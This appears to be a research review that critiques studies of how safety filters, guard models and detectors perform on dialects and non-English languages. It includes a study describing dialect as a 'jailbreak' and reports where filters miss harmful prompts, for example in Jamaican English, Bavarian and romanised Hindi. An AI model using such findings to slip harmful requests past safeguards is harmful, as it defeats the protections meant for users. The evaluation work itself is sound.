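Swearing clearly affects both classifiers, but most of the flagged tweets were still flagged after the swearing was replaced. Some of the substitutions failed, since only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets the researchers inspected had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. Both classifiers still flagged one tweet after "ass" was changed to "butt". After rewording, the first classifier gave a harsher label to 166 tweets and the second to 362. People who swear may also be saying ruder things, which would still be rude in milder words.

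The reworded tweets make up about an eighth of the 50,000. Rewording them lowers the share of all the AAE tweets labelled offensive from 28.5% to 24.6%. The full effect of swearing is probably larger, because the word list was incomplete.

It's less clear how much swearing contributes to the gap between AAE and standard English. Harris and colleagues did not reword any standard English tweets, which would have been a useful negative control. If milder words reduced flags just as much in those tweets, the classifiers would be reacting to anyone's swearing, and the gap would depend on how often each group swears and what the words mean to its members. The label also matters, because "offensive" in the first collection covers any text with profanity. Flagging a friendly tweet for its swearing is therefore consistent with the definition the classifier learned.

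Tweets containing grammar associated with the dialect were flagged about as often as tweets overall. The researchers searched for constructions such as "finna" (about to), the habitual "be" in "he be working", "ain't", and double negatives. Depending on the category, the first classifier labelled 25.4–28.7% of the matching tweets offensive, compared with 28.5% of all the tweets. The second labelled 20.3–21.7% abusive, compared with 19.9%.

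This rules out less than it seems to, because the comparison was with other AAE tweets, which could still be full of AAE grammar and spelling without containing any of the listed constructions. The result suggests that these constructions add little to the score of a tweet already in AAE. Testing whether AAE grammar raises the score of an otherwise standard sentence would require changing the grammar while keeping the words the same, a comparison that Harris and colleagues recommend for future work.

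### Image filters in five dialects

In August 2026, Kim and colleagues published an audit that used paired rewrites to test safety filters for image generators. They started with 4,616 image prompts in standard English. The 2,216 harmful prompts came from a benchmark with 14 categories, such as drug crime and gore, and the 2,400 harmless ones were expanded from photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts.

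They tested three text filters. NSFW-T is the small open classifier that flagged the photograph of an unmade bed. LatentGuard compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts. The third is OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives each filter's flag rate in standard English and the change in percentage points for each dialect.

| | NSFW-T: harmful | NSFW-T: harmless | LatentGuard: harmful | LatentGuard: harmless | OpenAI: harmful | OpenAI: harmless |
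|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 71.6% | 15.6% | 37.3% | 3.8% | 30.0% | 0.2% |
| AAE | +16.5 | +16.8 | +15.1 | +4.3 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| Chicano | +4.5 | +28.2 | +7.9 | −1.0 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| Singaporean | +2.4 | +5.7 | +4.7 | +4.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Indian | −2.2 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Jamaican | +1.6 | −7.5 | +4.4 | +2.7 | −4.6 | 0.0 |

Most of the changes for NSFW-T and LatentGuard are highly significant under McNemar's test. The same is true of the OpenAI filter's lower detection rates in every dialect except Indian English. The OpenAI filter's false positive rate did not change significantly in any dialect.

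NSFW-T has a different problem in each of its two worst dialects. In AAE, it flagged both harmful and harmless prompts about 17 percentage points more often, so the difference between the two rates stayed at 56 points. That looks like a shift in the scores, which a separate threshold for AAE could largely correct. In Chicano English, the difference fell to 32 points, so the filter was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

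LatentGuard missed fewer harmful prompts in AAE than in standard English, with its miss rate falling from 62.7% to 47.6%. Kim and colleagues describe this as "over-flagging", but flagging a harmful prompt is correct. LatentGuard's false positive rate did rise, from 3.8% to 8.1%. The OpenAI filter, by contrast, missed more harmful prompts in AAE. A general rule that unfamiliar English looks dangerous therefore can't explain the results for all three filters.

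The dialect of the prompt barely changed how harmful the images were when the image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, ran without its safeguards, so most of the effect arises where the system processes text. PromptGuard, a safeguard that adds a learned safety prompt to the user's request, spoiled harmless images 20 to 30 points more often in every dialect than in standard English. Safe Latent Diffusion, a safeguard that steers the image as it forms, showed no such increase. Spoiling was measured as a drop in similarity between the image and the original prompt, which can also result from a change of style or layout.

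In a smaller test outside English, the OpenAI filter's detection rate for harmful prompts was 7.7 percentage points lower in Bavarian than in standard German, and 2.5 points lower in Egyptian Arabic than in standard Arabic. False positives did not change significantly in either dialect.

### Typos as a control

Any unusual text might cause a filter to make errors, whatever dialect it's in. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts, using enough in each to make it as different from the original as the dialect version was. They measured the difference with CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as embeddings, and averaged the results over five random sets of typos. If the filters reacted only to unfamiliar text, the typos should have had about the same effect as the dialect.

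| AAE prompts | Change with dialect | Change with matched typos |
|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, harmless | +16.8 | 0.0 |
| NSFW-T, harmful | +16.5 | −3.8 |
| LatentGuard, harmless | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| LatentGuard, harmful | +15.1 | −3.6 |
| OpenAI, harmful | −3.1 | −1.2 |

The control separates dialect from noise most clearly for NSFW-T on harmless prompts, where typos added no false positives and AAE doubled them. Generic noise did affect some other filters, although Kim and colleagues conclude that its effect is negligible. Typos reproduced almost three quarters of LatentGuard's extra false positives in AAE. The OpenAI filter lost 4.6 points on harmful prompts in Jamaican English, and typos reproduced 2.8 of them. For these two filters, much of the apparent dialect effect may be a reaction to unfamiliar spelling.

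On harmful prompts, typos are a poor control because they damage the words that make a prompt harmful. One prompt about a "grotesque, fleshy monster" scored 0.77 on NSFW-T, and its five misspelled versions scored between 0.05 and 0.20. Kim and colleagues subtract the typo effect from the dialect effect, so the drop in scores from typos enlarges their estimate. For AAE, the "bias gap" of 20.2 points consists of a 16.5-point rise with dialect and a 3.8-point fall with typos.

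The matching also depends on how distance is measured. NSFW-T is built on a language model called DistilBERT, not on CLIP, so two texts that are equally far from the original in CLIP's space may not be equally far from it in DistilBERT's. OpenAI's model is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can match the distances inside it. The researchers found that dialect and typos move a text in somewhat different directions in CLIP's space, but the differences were small and they treat them as suggestive.

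### Slang in the rewrites

The most obvious alternative cause is that the rewrites are more casual as well as more dialectal, and typos don't test for this. The original prompts are terse lists of photographic terms, while the rewrites contain casual phrases that speakers of standard English also use. In the AAE version of one prompt, a boy on a skateboard is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the NSFW-T score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. In a Chicano English version of another, a train's lights are "all glowing and stuff", and the score rises from 0.15 to 0.93. In a harmful prompt, an "exhausted" teenager becomes "tired as hell".

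Kim and colleagues checked their rewrites by having a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translate them back into standard English. An automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the rewrites kept the meaning, but the check can't detect added slang or mild swearing, because translating into standard English would normally remove both. For example, "tired as hell" can come back as "exhausted" and pass.

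The rewriting instructions may also matter. GPT-5.4 had to keep the original intensity and specific terminology of harmful prompts, but it only had to put harmless prompts into the dialect. The Chicano English versions of harmful prompts had an average CLIP similarity of 0.90 to their originals. The harmless ones averaged 0.61, the lowest of any dialect, and NSFW-T's false positives rose most on them. The looser instructions for harmless prompts may have left more room for slang.

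Indian English is central to the audit's argument because the text filters treated it almost like standard English. Kim and colleagues infer from this that filters penalise the features of marginalised dialects in particular, not unfamiliar grammar in general. For harmful prompts, this is weak evidence because the Indian English rewrites hardly changed the text. Their similarity to the originals was 0.97, compared with 0.81 for AAE and 0.70 for Jamaican English.

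The null result is more informative for harmless prompts. The Indian English rewrites were about as similar to the originals (0.75) as the Singaporean English ones (0.74), yet NSFW-T's false positives rose by 0.1 points in Indian English and 5.7 in Singaporean. So the amount of change does not explain the difference, though the kind of change might, if the Indian English rewrites contain less slang. Jamaican English also doesn't fit the theory about marginalised dialects well, since its rewrites differ more from the originals and NSFW-T flagged fewer of them. However, PromptGuard, unlike the text filters, spoiled harmless images more often in Indian English, by 19.5 points.

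A better control would vary slang and dialect separately. The auditor would ask the same rewriter for four versions of each prompt. The false positive rates below are invented to show how to interpret the results.

| | Neutral words | Slang |
|---|---|---|
| Standard grammar and spelling | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Dialect grammar and spelling | 10.5% | 15.0% |

An ordinary paired test would compare the top left cell with the bottom right and report a dialect penalty of 5 points. But slang adds 4 of those points even in standard English, while dialect adds half a point when the words are neutral. The remaining half point appears only when the two occur together. Speakers of the dialect should judge whether the neutral dialect version sounds like something they would write.

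If people who speak the dialect use more slang when they write prompts, slang is a mediator and the whole 5 points is a burden on them. An engineer can still use the breakdown to decide what to repair. Kim and colleagues show convincingly that these filters respond to these rewrites, and their further experiment with a retrained filter is relevant to where that response came from. They haven't shown that dialect, as distinct from casual English, causes NSFW-T's false positives.

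### Rewriting by rule

Rewriting text with fixed rules avoids adding slang, because the rules make only the changes programmed into them. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) applied a published set of 189 grammatical rules to news articles, tweets and political claims to produce versions in 50 English dialects. It kept 194,960 rewritten texts and used them to test 16 disinformation detectors, which classify a text as real or fake.

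They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of fake items a detector catches with the share of flagged items that are fake. For nine of the ten detectors trained on standard English, F1 fell by 1.4 to 3.6 points when the human-written texts were in dialect. The tenth improved by 11.4 points, probably because it scored poorly on standard text to begin with. F1 rose by 0.4 to 1.9 points when AI-written texts were rewritten in the same way. Lucas and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that detectors judge human texts by stylistic cues that the rules disturb, and AI texts by statistical traces that the rules leave intact.

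Many of the rewrites are hard to recognise as any real variety of English. In one, meant to be Welsh English, a question beginning "How can I develop malware" became "How can She in antivirus software develop malware to exploit vulnerabilities?" A Newfoundland English version includes "people are a-required for wear face coverings when they sees someone". Others are missing words such as "among" and "for", or the number in "covid-19".

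Lucas and colleagues measured the quality of the rewrites by having a language model compare each one with its original and check every change against an atlas of English dialects. On average, only about 20% of the changes in human-written texts, and 10% in AI-written ones, were valid features of the intended dialect. Of the rewrites they kept, 32% of the human-written ones contained no valid feature. The model's judgements may be too strict, since in earlier tests of the rules, native speakers accepted more than 95% of the results. But the researchers did not use the model's judgements to filter the texts, so any garbling it detected stayed in the data.

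The paper presents its results as a lower bound on the harm to real speakers, on the grounds that natural dialect differs from standard English in more ways than the test text does. The lower bound doesn't follow if the detectors were reacting to scrambled sentences. A real speaker's text might differ more from standard English and still be easier to classify, because it makes sense.

Chicano English is a rough negative control, because the rules hardly changed those texts. The detector BERT-Large had an F1 of 98.1% on standard English, 96.9% on Chicano English and 96.6% on average across the dialects. Most of the average loss therefore appeared even in texts that the rules had barely changed. The same is true of three other detectors, DeBERTa-Large, mDeBERTa and mBERT. Something else about the rewritten sets may be responsible, such as which texts were left after the quality filter removed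 29% of the Chicano English rewrites.

Three older kinds of detector behaved differently. Their scores rose slightly or held steady on Chicano English, but on Pure Fiji English, one of the most heavily altered varieties, one detector's score fell from 98.1% to 83.4% and another's from 97.5% to 81.2%. These detectors react to the size of the alteration. A control that dropped and reordered the same number of words without adding dialect features would show whether garbling alone is enough to lower the scores.

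Some of the paper's results also conflict. It reports that DeBERTa-Large's F1 fell 1.5 points to 94.7% on human-written dialect, but its error analysis of the same experiment describes the model as giving every text the same label. A model that did so could not have an F1 near 95% when the score is averaged over real and fake items. Until someone resolves this conflict, the small average losses are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

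### Sounding Black and saying so

A chatbot can learn about a user's background from dialect or from a direct statement, and it may react differently to each. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026) compared the two using the open models Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Each model had to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics under six conditions, for 26,628 responses in total.

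In three conditions, the user introduced himself in standard English as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive and needed help. In the other three, he gave no identity, and the instruction was in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The sentence to complete was always in standard English. No condition combines a dialect with a stated identity, so the study can't show how the two interact, although Haq and Saldías call the design factorial.

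The paper's main claim is that dialect acts as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's safety training. Qwen never refused in any condition, so the evidence on refusals comes from Gemma alone. Of Gemma's 1,743 recorded refusals, only 38 were on policy grounds. The other 97.8% were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt.

| Instruction to Gemma | Evasions in 2,219 responses |
|---|---|
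| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 (28.4%) |
| AAE, no stated identity | 116 (5.2%) |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 (4.3%) |
| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 (0.7%) |

The relevant comparison for dialect is AAE against standard English with no stated identity, and there AAE produced slightly more evasions. The large reduction appears only when Haq and Saldías compare dialect with the introductions, which raised evasions for everyone. The White and Singaporean versions together account for the remaining 848 evasions, or 19.1% of the responses to those versions.

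These totals can't show whether the small difference between AAE and standard English is due to chance, because McNemar's test depends on how many prompts failed in only one condition. If no prompt failed in both, the split would be 116 to 95, with a p-value of about 0.15. If all 95 prompts that failed in standard English also failed in AAE, the split would be 21 to 0, with a p-value of about 0.000001.

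Most of the evasions may have little to do with a safety filter. The task was to continue a fragment such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of", and when the prompt first says that a sales executive needs help, a request for the rest of the message is a reasonable reply. That would explain why all the introductions increased evasions, but not why the Black version increased them most. In the researchers' regression, the Black version made a refusal an estimated 7.5 percentage points more likely than the White version did. Those two prompts differ by a single word, so this is the study's cleanest comparison, but it tests the effect of stated race rather than dialect.

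The comparison between dialects is weaker because it used only one instruction per dialect, repeated 2,219 times. The AAE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", while the standard one didn't mention needing help. The Singlish instruction did mention it, and also asked for "one short sentence answer", which may have made the task clearer. Thousands of responses can establish that Gemma handled these particular sentences differently, but the sample is still one sentence per dialect. Twenty instructions per dialect, written by people who speak it and matched for content, would test the dialect itself. An introduction that mentioned only the user's job would show how many of the evasions have nothing to do with race.

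## Is it the language, or the translation and the particular request?

Safety systems often perform worse outside English, and the usual explanation is that they were trained on too little data in other languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) give this explanation for why Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, flagged 42.6% of requests to spread misinformation in English and 9.1% in Igbo. They made the requests by turning false claims that had actually circulated into 440 templates, filling in names from 195 countries, and translating everything into eight languages.

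Scarce data could explain the Igbo result, but it doesn't explain the results in the other languages well. The guard model flagged 50.3% of the requests in Urdu, 42.2% in Nepali and 37.8% in French, although there is far more French text online than Urdu or Nepali. The collection also contains no harmless requests, so the high rate in Urdu may only mean that the model flags Urdu text more readily, whether or not it is harmful.

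Other evidence for the usual explanation comes from very small tests. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and 35–55% in West African languages. The test used only 14 requests, so a different result on one request would change the refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

The amount of training data is only one of the things that change when a test moves from English to another language:

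- **Translation:** the translator may soften a request, garble it or change its meaning.
- **Script:** models split some scripts into many more fragments than others, which can make the text harder to process.
- **Cultural reference:** an American agency or insult may mean little to a reader in Thailand.
- **Difficulty:** if local authors write the test, each language has different requests, and some sets will be harder than others.
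- **Comprehension:** a model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't carry it out, which looks like caution.
- **The judge:** the person or model that grades the replies may be less accurate in some languages.

More training data doesn't guarantee better results either. PolyGuard did badly on Arabic and romanised Hindi although its developers had trained it on both. A guard model can also learn to treat a language itself as a sign of harm if most of its training examples in that language are harmful.

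### Differential item functioning

Educational testers have a method for a similar problem. If one group of students does worse on an exam, they may know less about the subject, or some of the questions may be unfair to them. For example, a maths problem about baseball scores may be harder for students who have never seen the game.

Differential item functioning means that people with the same ability have different chances of answering a question correctly, depending on their group. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that a difference in the groups' overall results is not enough to show this, because the groups may differ in ability. A simple check is to compare the groups' answers to one question among students with similar total scores. Even then, a difference is only a reason to inspect the question, not proof that it is unfair.

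Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied this method to chatbots. The AI models are the students, harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. Every model takes the test in every language. The chance of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the sigmoid function, which here gives a probability. The other symbols are:

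- **θ**, the model's general safety
- **δ**, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English
- **β**, how hard the request is to handle safely in English
- **γ**, how much harder requests are in this language in general
- **τ**, how much harder this particular request is in this language, beyond γ
- **α**, how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones

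In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = −1, and δ is zero in the other language too.

| Case | Value inside the sigmoid | Chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1 − (−1) = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Another language, γ = 0.2 | 1 − (−1 + 0.2) = 1.8 | 0.86 |
| The same language, one request with τ = 1.5 | 1 − (−1 + 0.2 + 1.5) = 0.3 | 0.57 |

The language itself accounts for a drop of two percentage points, and the problem with one request accounts for another 28. If a tenth of the requests had a τ of 1.5 and the rest had none, the average in this language would be 0.83. More than half of the five-point gap with English would come from that tenth, but an auditor who saw only the averages would attribute the whole gap to the language.

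### Why the model needs anchors

We can't separate γ from τ using the replies alone. If γ rises by 0.8 and every request's τ falls by 0.8, each sum and every predicted reply stay the same. The table adapts an example from Wallin and Huang with five requests.

| Assumption | γ | τ₁ | τ₂ | τ₃ | τ₄ | τ₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests 1–3 are unaffected by language | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
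| Request 5 is unaffected by language | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |

The first row describes a language no harder than English and two troublesome requests, while the second describes a much harder language and several oddly easy requests. An engineer who believed the first would inspect the two requests, but one who believed the second might collect more training data. No number of replies could show which is right, because both rows fit them equally well.

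An anchor item is a question that the analyst assumes works the same way in every group. It fixes the scale, as requests 1–3 do in the first row. If the anchor is faulty, the model still produces an answer, but the anchor's fault shows up in the results for the other requests. Without a known anchor, the data show only how requests differ from one another. Relative to request 1, request 5 is 0.8 harder than it was in English, but the data can't show which of the two changed.

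In education, analysts often have outside grounds for choosing an anchor. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes an exam question that was a natural candidate because analysts could expect it to work the same way for both groups of students. When analysts don't know of such a question, they can assume that most questions are unaffected and choose the scale that keeps the τ values small. In the example, this method recovers the first row because three of the five requests are unaffected. It would fail if most requests had become harder.

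Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors statistically. They discarded requests that models almost always or almost never handled safely, then kept the 40 whose results differed least between English and the other languages. They also assumed that most τ values are near zero. An older method of choosing anchors, applied to all the requests, had left γ and the average τ almost inseparable, with an absolute correlation of 0.94.

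They tested their method on simulated data, where they knew which requests were faulty. When half the requests were faulty but the faults were split evenly between making requests harder and making them easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all the faults made requests harder, 60% of the anchors were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. A version meant to resemble the real data gave 27%, but its faults were based on the study's own estimates of τ, so it can't fully confirm those estimates.

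This limits what the study can establish about translation. If translation made most Swahili requests harder to handle safely, γ, the term for the Swahili language, would probably include that shared effect, and τ would include only the unusual requests. Anchors also can't separate γ from δ. If every model is less safe in Swahili by the same amount, the replies are equally consistent with the language being harder and with the models being worse at it.

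### When English is the least safe language

The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests that human translators had translated into nine other languages. The researchers tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for the randomness of its output. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The researchers collected ten replies to each request in each language from each configuration, about 1.9 million in total, and used GPT-5.2 to grade them.

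English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if scarce training data made a language less safe, but the 22 are not independent, because they come from a few models run at several settings, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok and all four of DeepSeek's. When the researchers used one configuration per model, English came last for 6 of 16 models. If the ten languages were equally safe, it would come last for one or two by chance.

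The reversal is clearest in Grok, which gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's rate was only about 3% overall, so its ranking of languages depends on a small number of unsafe replies.

English might do worst because MultiJail's requests were written in English, where their wording is most natural. Results from a second collection, XSafety, make this less likely. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced XSafety, reports that most of the source material was Chinese, so sentences tied to Chinese culture were removed and professional translators produced the other versions. Most of the English requests are therefore translations, yet English was still least safe for 22 of the 53 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested on XSafety. The set of models differed from the MultiJail test, with eight fewer Grok configurations and eight from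 OpenAI.

The data partly support the usual explanation. In Javanese and Swahili, the two languages with the least training data, τ was larger than the language's general effect for 44% and 34% of requests, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. But language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ. Most of the variation was specific to particular requests. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.90, so it was not mainly noise.

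The τ values also improved predictions. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the results, the model's AUC for predicting them was 0.94 with τ and 0.89 without it. When they hid a whole language, the AUC was 0.88 with or without τ, because request-specific gaps in one language can't be learned from the others.

### How much translation explains

Four automatic measures of translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so better translations had slightly smaller gaps. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Three native speakers also rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.01).

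The 1% probably understates how much translation quality matters, because the automatic measures agreed only weakly with the native speakers (correlations of 0.09 in Chinese, 0.24 in Thai and 0.29 in Bengali), and a noisy measure of quality explains less than quality itself does. Correlation is also a poor way to detect rare but serious faults. The native speakers gave 89% of the translations one of the two highest marks, so most of the data can't show the effect of a bad translation.

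The 40 translations that the researchers rated poor or unintelligible had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. In the worked example, that would lower the chance of a safe reply from 84% to 77%. The researchers also found six severe mistranslations among the requests with the most extreme gaps, but expected only about two by chance.

One request about car theft accounts for seven of the 15 largest τ values, in languages as different as Swahili, Korean and Italian. The Bengali translation had turned it into a question about warming up a car. Because the gap also appears in Italian, scarce training data is an unlikely cause. An English idiom that translators struggled with is more plausible.

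That request also affects one of the study's broader findings. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest gaps cluster in physical crimes, especially theft. Among the 100 largest values of τ, the 18 for theft average 4.0, well above most categories. Seven of those 18 come from this request, and the other 11 average about 2.1, no higher than the average for discrimination. The clustering in weapons, where the average is 2.7, doesn't depend on this request.

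The grading scale may explain why a mistranslation into a harmless question would count as a safety failure. Both of its "safe" grades describe a refusal, so a helpful answer about warming up a car fits neither. The same problem can arise with requests that were harmless to begin with. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English requests as benign or mostly benign. Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, separately found requests in MultiJail that look harmless but are labeled harmful.

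Good translations can have large gaps too. Native speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translation ratings and extreme τ values, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the second language. There was no comparison group. If 12 in 30 requests with a τ near zero also had such mismatches, the mismatches wouldn't explain the gaps.

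The judge is another possible cause. Three AI judges graded the same 9,450 replies, and their disagreement correlated only weakly with the size of τ (0.10). But they disagreed on 17.7% of the replies to the 100 requests with the largest gaps, compared with 9.8% elsewhere. As with translation, the judge matters little on average but more in the extreme cases, which a developer would examine first.

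### Checking that the model understood

A model that can't read a request will usually fail to help with it, so a safety test may count incomprehension as safety. Zhang and colleagues checked this in Grok by having another model sort its replies. Replies counted as incomprehension if they were unrelated to the request or stated that Grok couldn't understand the language. These made up 4.0% of replies in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and under 1% in Bengali and English. After the researchers removed them, English still had the highest unsafe rate, at 22.3% compared with 16.1% in Javanese.

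The check rules out open confusion as the main cause of the reversal. It can't detect a model that recognises one alarming word, misses the rest and refuses, because every refusal of a harmful request counted as genuine. Harmless requests on the same subjects would be a useful negative control. Suppose a model refuses 88% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones in English, but 93% and 60% in Javanese. The results for harmful requests alone would make it look safer in Javanese, but the results for harmless ones would show that it refuses most requests in that language, harmful or not.

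*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in ten African languages and used a language model to grade each reply for safety and language quality. The paper uses the term "incidental non-assistance" for replies too garbled to help anyone. The scores below are out of 100.

| Model | Safety: English | Safety: African languages | Language quality: English | Language quality: African languages |
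|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

In the weaker models, safety and language quality fell together. A test that measured only whether the model helped with the harmful request would have given many of the garbled replies full marks. The strongest model lost just two points for safety, so poor handling of these languages isn't inevitable.

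### From refusals to flags

Zhang and colleagues measured whether chatbots refused, not whether a separate classifier flagged the messages. Their count of 22 configurations is therefore not evidence of how often guard models fail in English, and their estimates of γ and τ don't apply to guard models.

A chatbot that doesn't understand a harmful request tends to look safe because it gives no useful help, but a guard model that doesn't understand the request tends to let it through, as the guard models did with romanised Hindi. A language in which chatbots seem unusually cautious could therefore be one in which guard models miss harmful requests most often.

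The method does carry over to guard models. An auditor could run many of them on the same harmful messages in several languages and record whether each message is flagged, instead of whether the reply is safe. With only one classifier, the auditor couldn't tell whether a message was missed because it is hard to classify or because the classifier is weak. Harmless messages would need a separate analysis, because a message that is easy to flag wrongly in one language isn't necessarily related to one that is easy to miss.

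Vajjala ran five safety classifiers on MultiJail, so the faulty translations affect those results too. If a request lost its harmful meaning in translation, a classifier that correctly let it through would have been marked wrong.

### Translated and locally written tests

If translation causes the gap between English and other languages, the gap should shrink when local people write the test. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of this for guard models. It evaluates 20 models in seven Southeast Asian languages on three sets of requests, each with an English version.

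For the first set, the researchers machine-translated requests from English collections and had bilingual annotators correct the translations. For the second, native speakers wrote safe and harmful requests about local topics in both their own language and English. The third contains requests for content that encourages things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a local taboo. The researchers generated these requests in English from templates, and professionals translated them.

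The scores are the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises across all thresholds what share of harmful requests a model catches and what share of its flags are correct. A perfect score is 100.

| Guard model | Translated: English | Translated: local | Locally written: English | Locally written: local | Taboos: English | Taboos: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
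| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86.0 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 52.2 | 55.7 |
| LionGuard-2 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 95.8 | 78.5 | 46.7 | 41.9 |

On average, scores fell by 5.7 points from English to the local language on the translated set and by 6.1 on the locally written one, so clumsy translation probably doesn't cause most of the gap. Individual models varied, with a smaller gap on the locally written set for Qwen3Guard and a larger one for LionGuard-2. The locally written requests were also easier, which leaves little room for the stronger models' scores to differ between languages.

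The taboo set lowered scores far more than any change of language did. Models scored about 36 points lower on it than on the translated set, in both English and the local languages. An auditor who tested only in Thai or Burmese could easily have blamed the language for the low scores.

Some of those 36 points are an artefact of the measure. A model that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful cases, so it gets 50 on a balanced set and 20 on a set where a fifth of the cases are harmful. The first two sets are balanced, but the taboo set has a lower share of harmful cases because annotators called many of its requests "sensitive" and the researchers counted these as safe. AUC doesn't depend on that share and would have allowed a fairer comparison. The problem doesn't affect the gap between English and the local languages within the taboo set, because both versions contain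 the same requests.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) also found that local wording made little difference. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful requests, then rewrote them to suit local usage. On average, small chatbots had a 1.05% chance of beginning a standard refusal to the literal translations and a 1.15% chance for the localised versions.

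They also examined the models' internal states, measuring how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English reappeared in the other languages. It was less than 10% in 11 of 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where it was 27% for literal requests and 28% for localised ones. Oppong and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The models split Amharic into so many fragments that this alone may have distorted the measurements, and they often answered in garbled text or the wrong language, which lowers the measured chance of a refusal. The study tested chatbots with 7–8 billion parameters, not guard models, so it supports the finding about local wording only indirectly.

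Of the four collections in Vajjala's study, the classifiers had their best average performance on the only one that people had written separately in each language. This seems to favour locally written tests, but that collection also contains different requests and types of harm, and its requests may have been easier to recognise.

Most collections can't separate these causes because they vary either the language or the content. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) notes that translated tests inherit the types of harm in their English source. LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, combines translated, adapted and locally written requests. But Zhang and colleagues point out that only a fraction are locally written, and that those have no matching versions in other languages. A difference in results between its translated and local requests could therefore come from their content.

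Labels such as "native" also need checking. Azime and colleagues compare "native" African-language requests with "English translations", but the "native" requests began as English text written by a language model. Native speakers then corrected machine translations of that text, so the content is local but the wording comes from English. On identical requests in the African languages, Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while most of the other guard models mostly flagged harmless requests. A shortage of training data doesn't by itself predict either error.

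Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied language and setting separately in *ROK-FORTRESS* and found that the effect of language depended on both the setting and the wording of the request. They wrote four versions of each culture-specific request, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions, and paired each harmful request with a harmless one. Chatbots generally produced less harmful content in Korean, but a Korean setting partly offset this reduction in some models. When the requests were worded plainly, the reduction was small in closed models, and open models produced more harmful content in Korean than in English.

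Because those requests started in English, the design still can't separate the effect of Korean from the effect of translation. An auditor could separate them by translating in both directions. Korean authors would write half the requests and American authors the other half, and translators would put each request into the other language. If a guard model did worse on the translated version in either language, translation would be the likely cause. If it did worse in Korean regardless of the original language, the language would be the better explanation.

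## Why do AI-text detectors flag some human writers?

AI-text detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. They differ from safety classifiers, which judge whether content is harmful, but researchers have tested one causal explanation of detector errors in several ways. The explanation is that detectors flag predictable writing, and people write more predictably in a second language. A false positive here is a human text that a detector labels as AI-written.

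### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If a misspelling lowers the second token's probability to 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 25.

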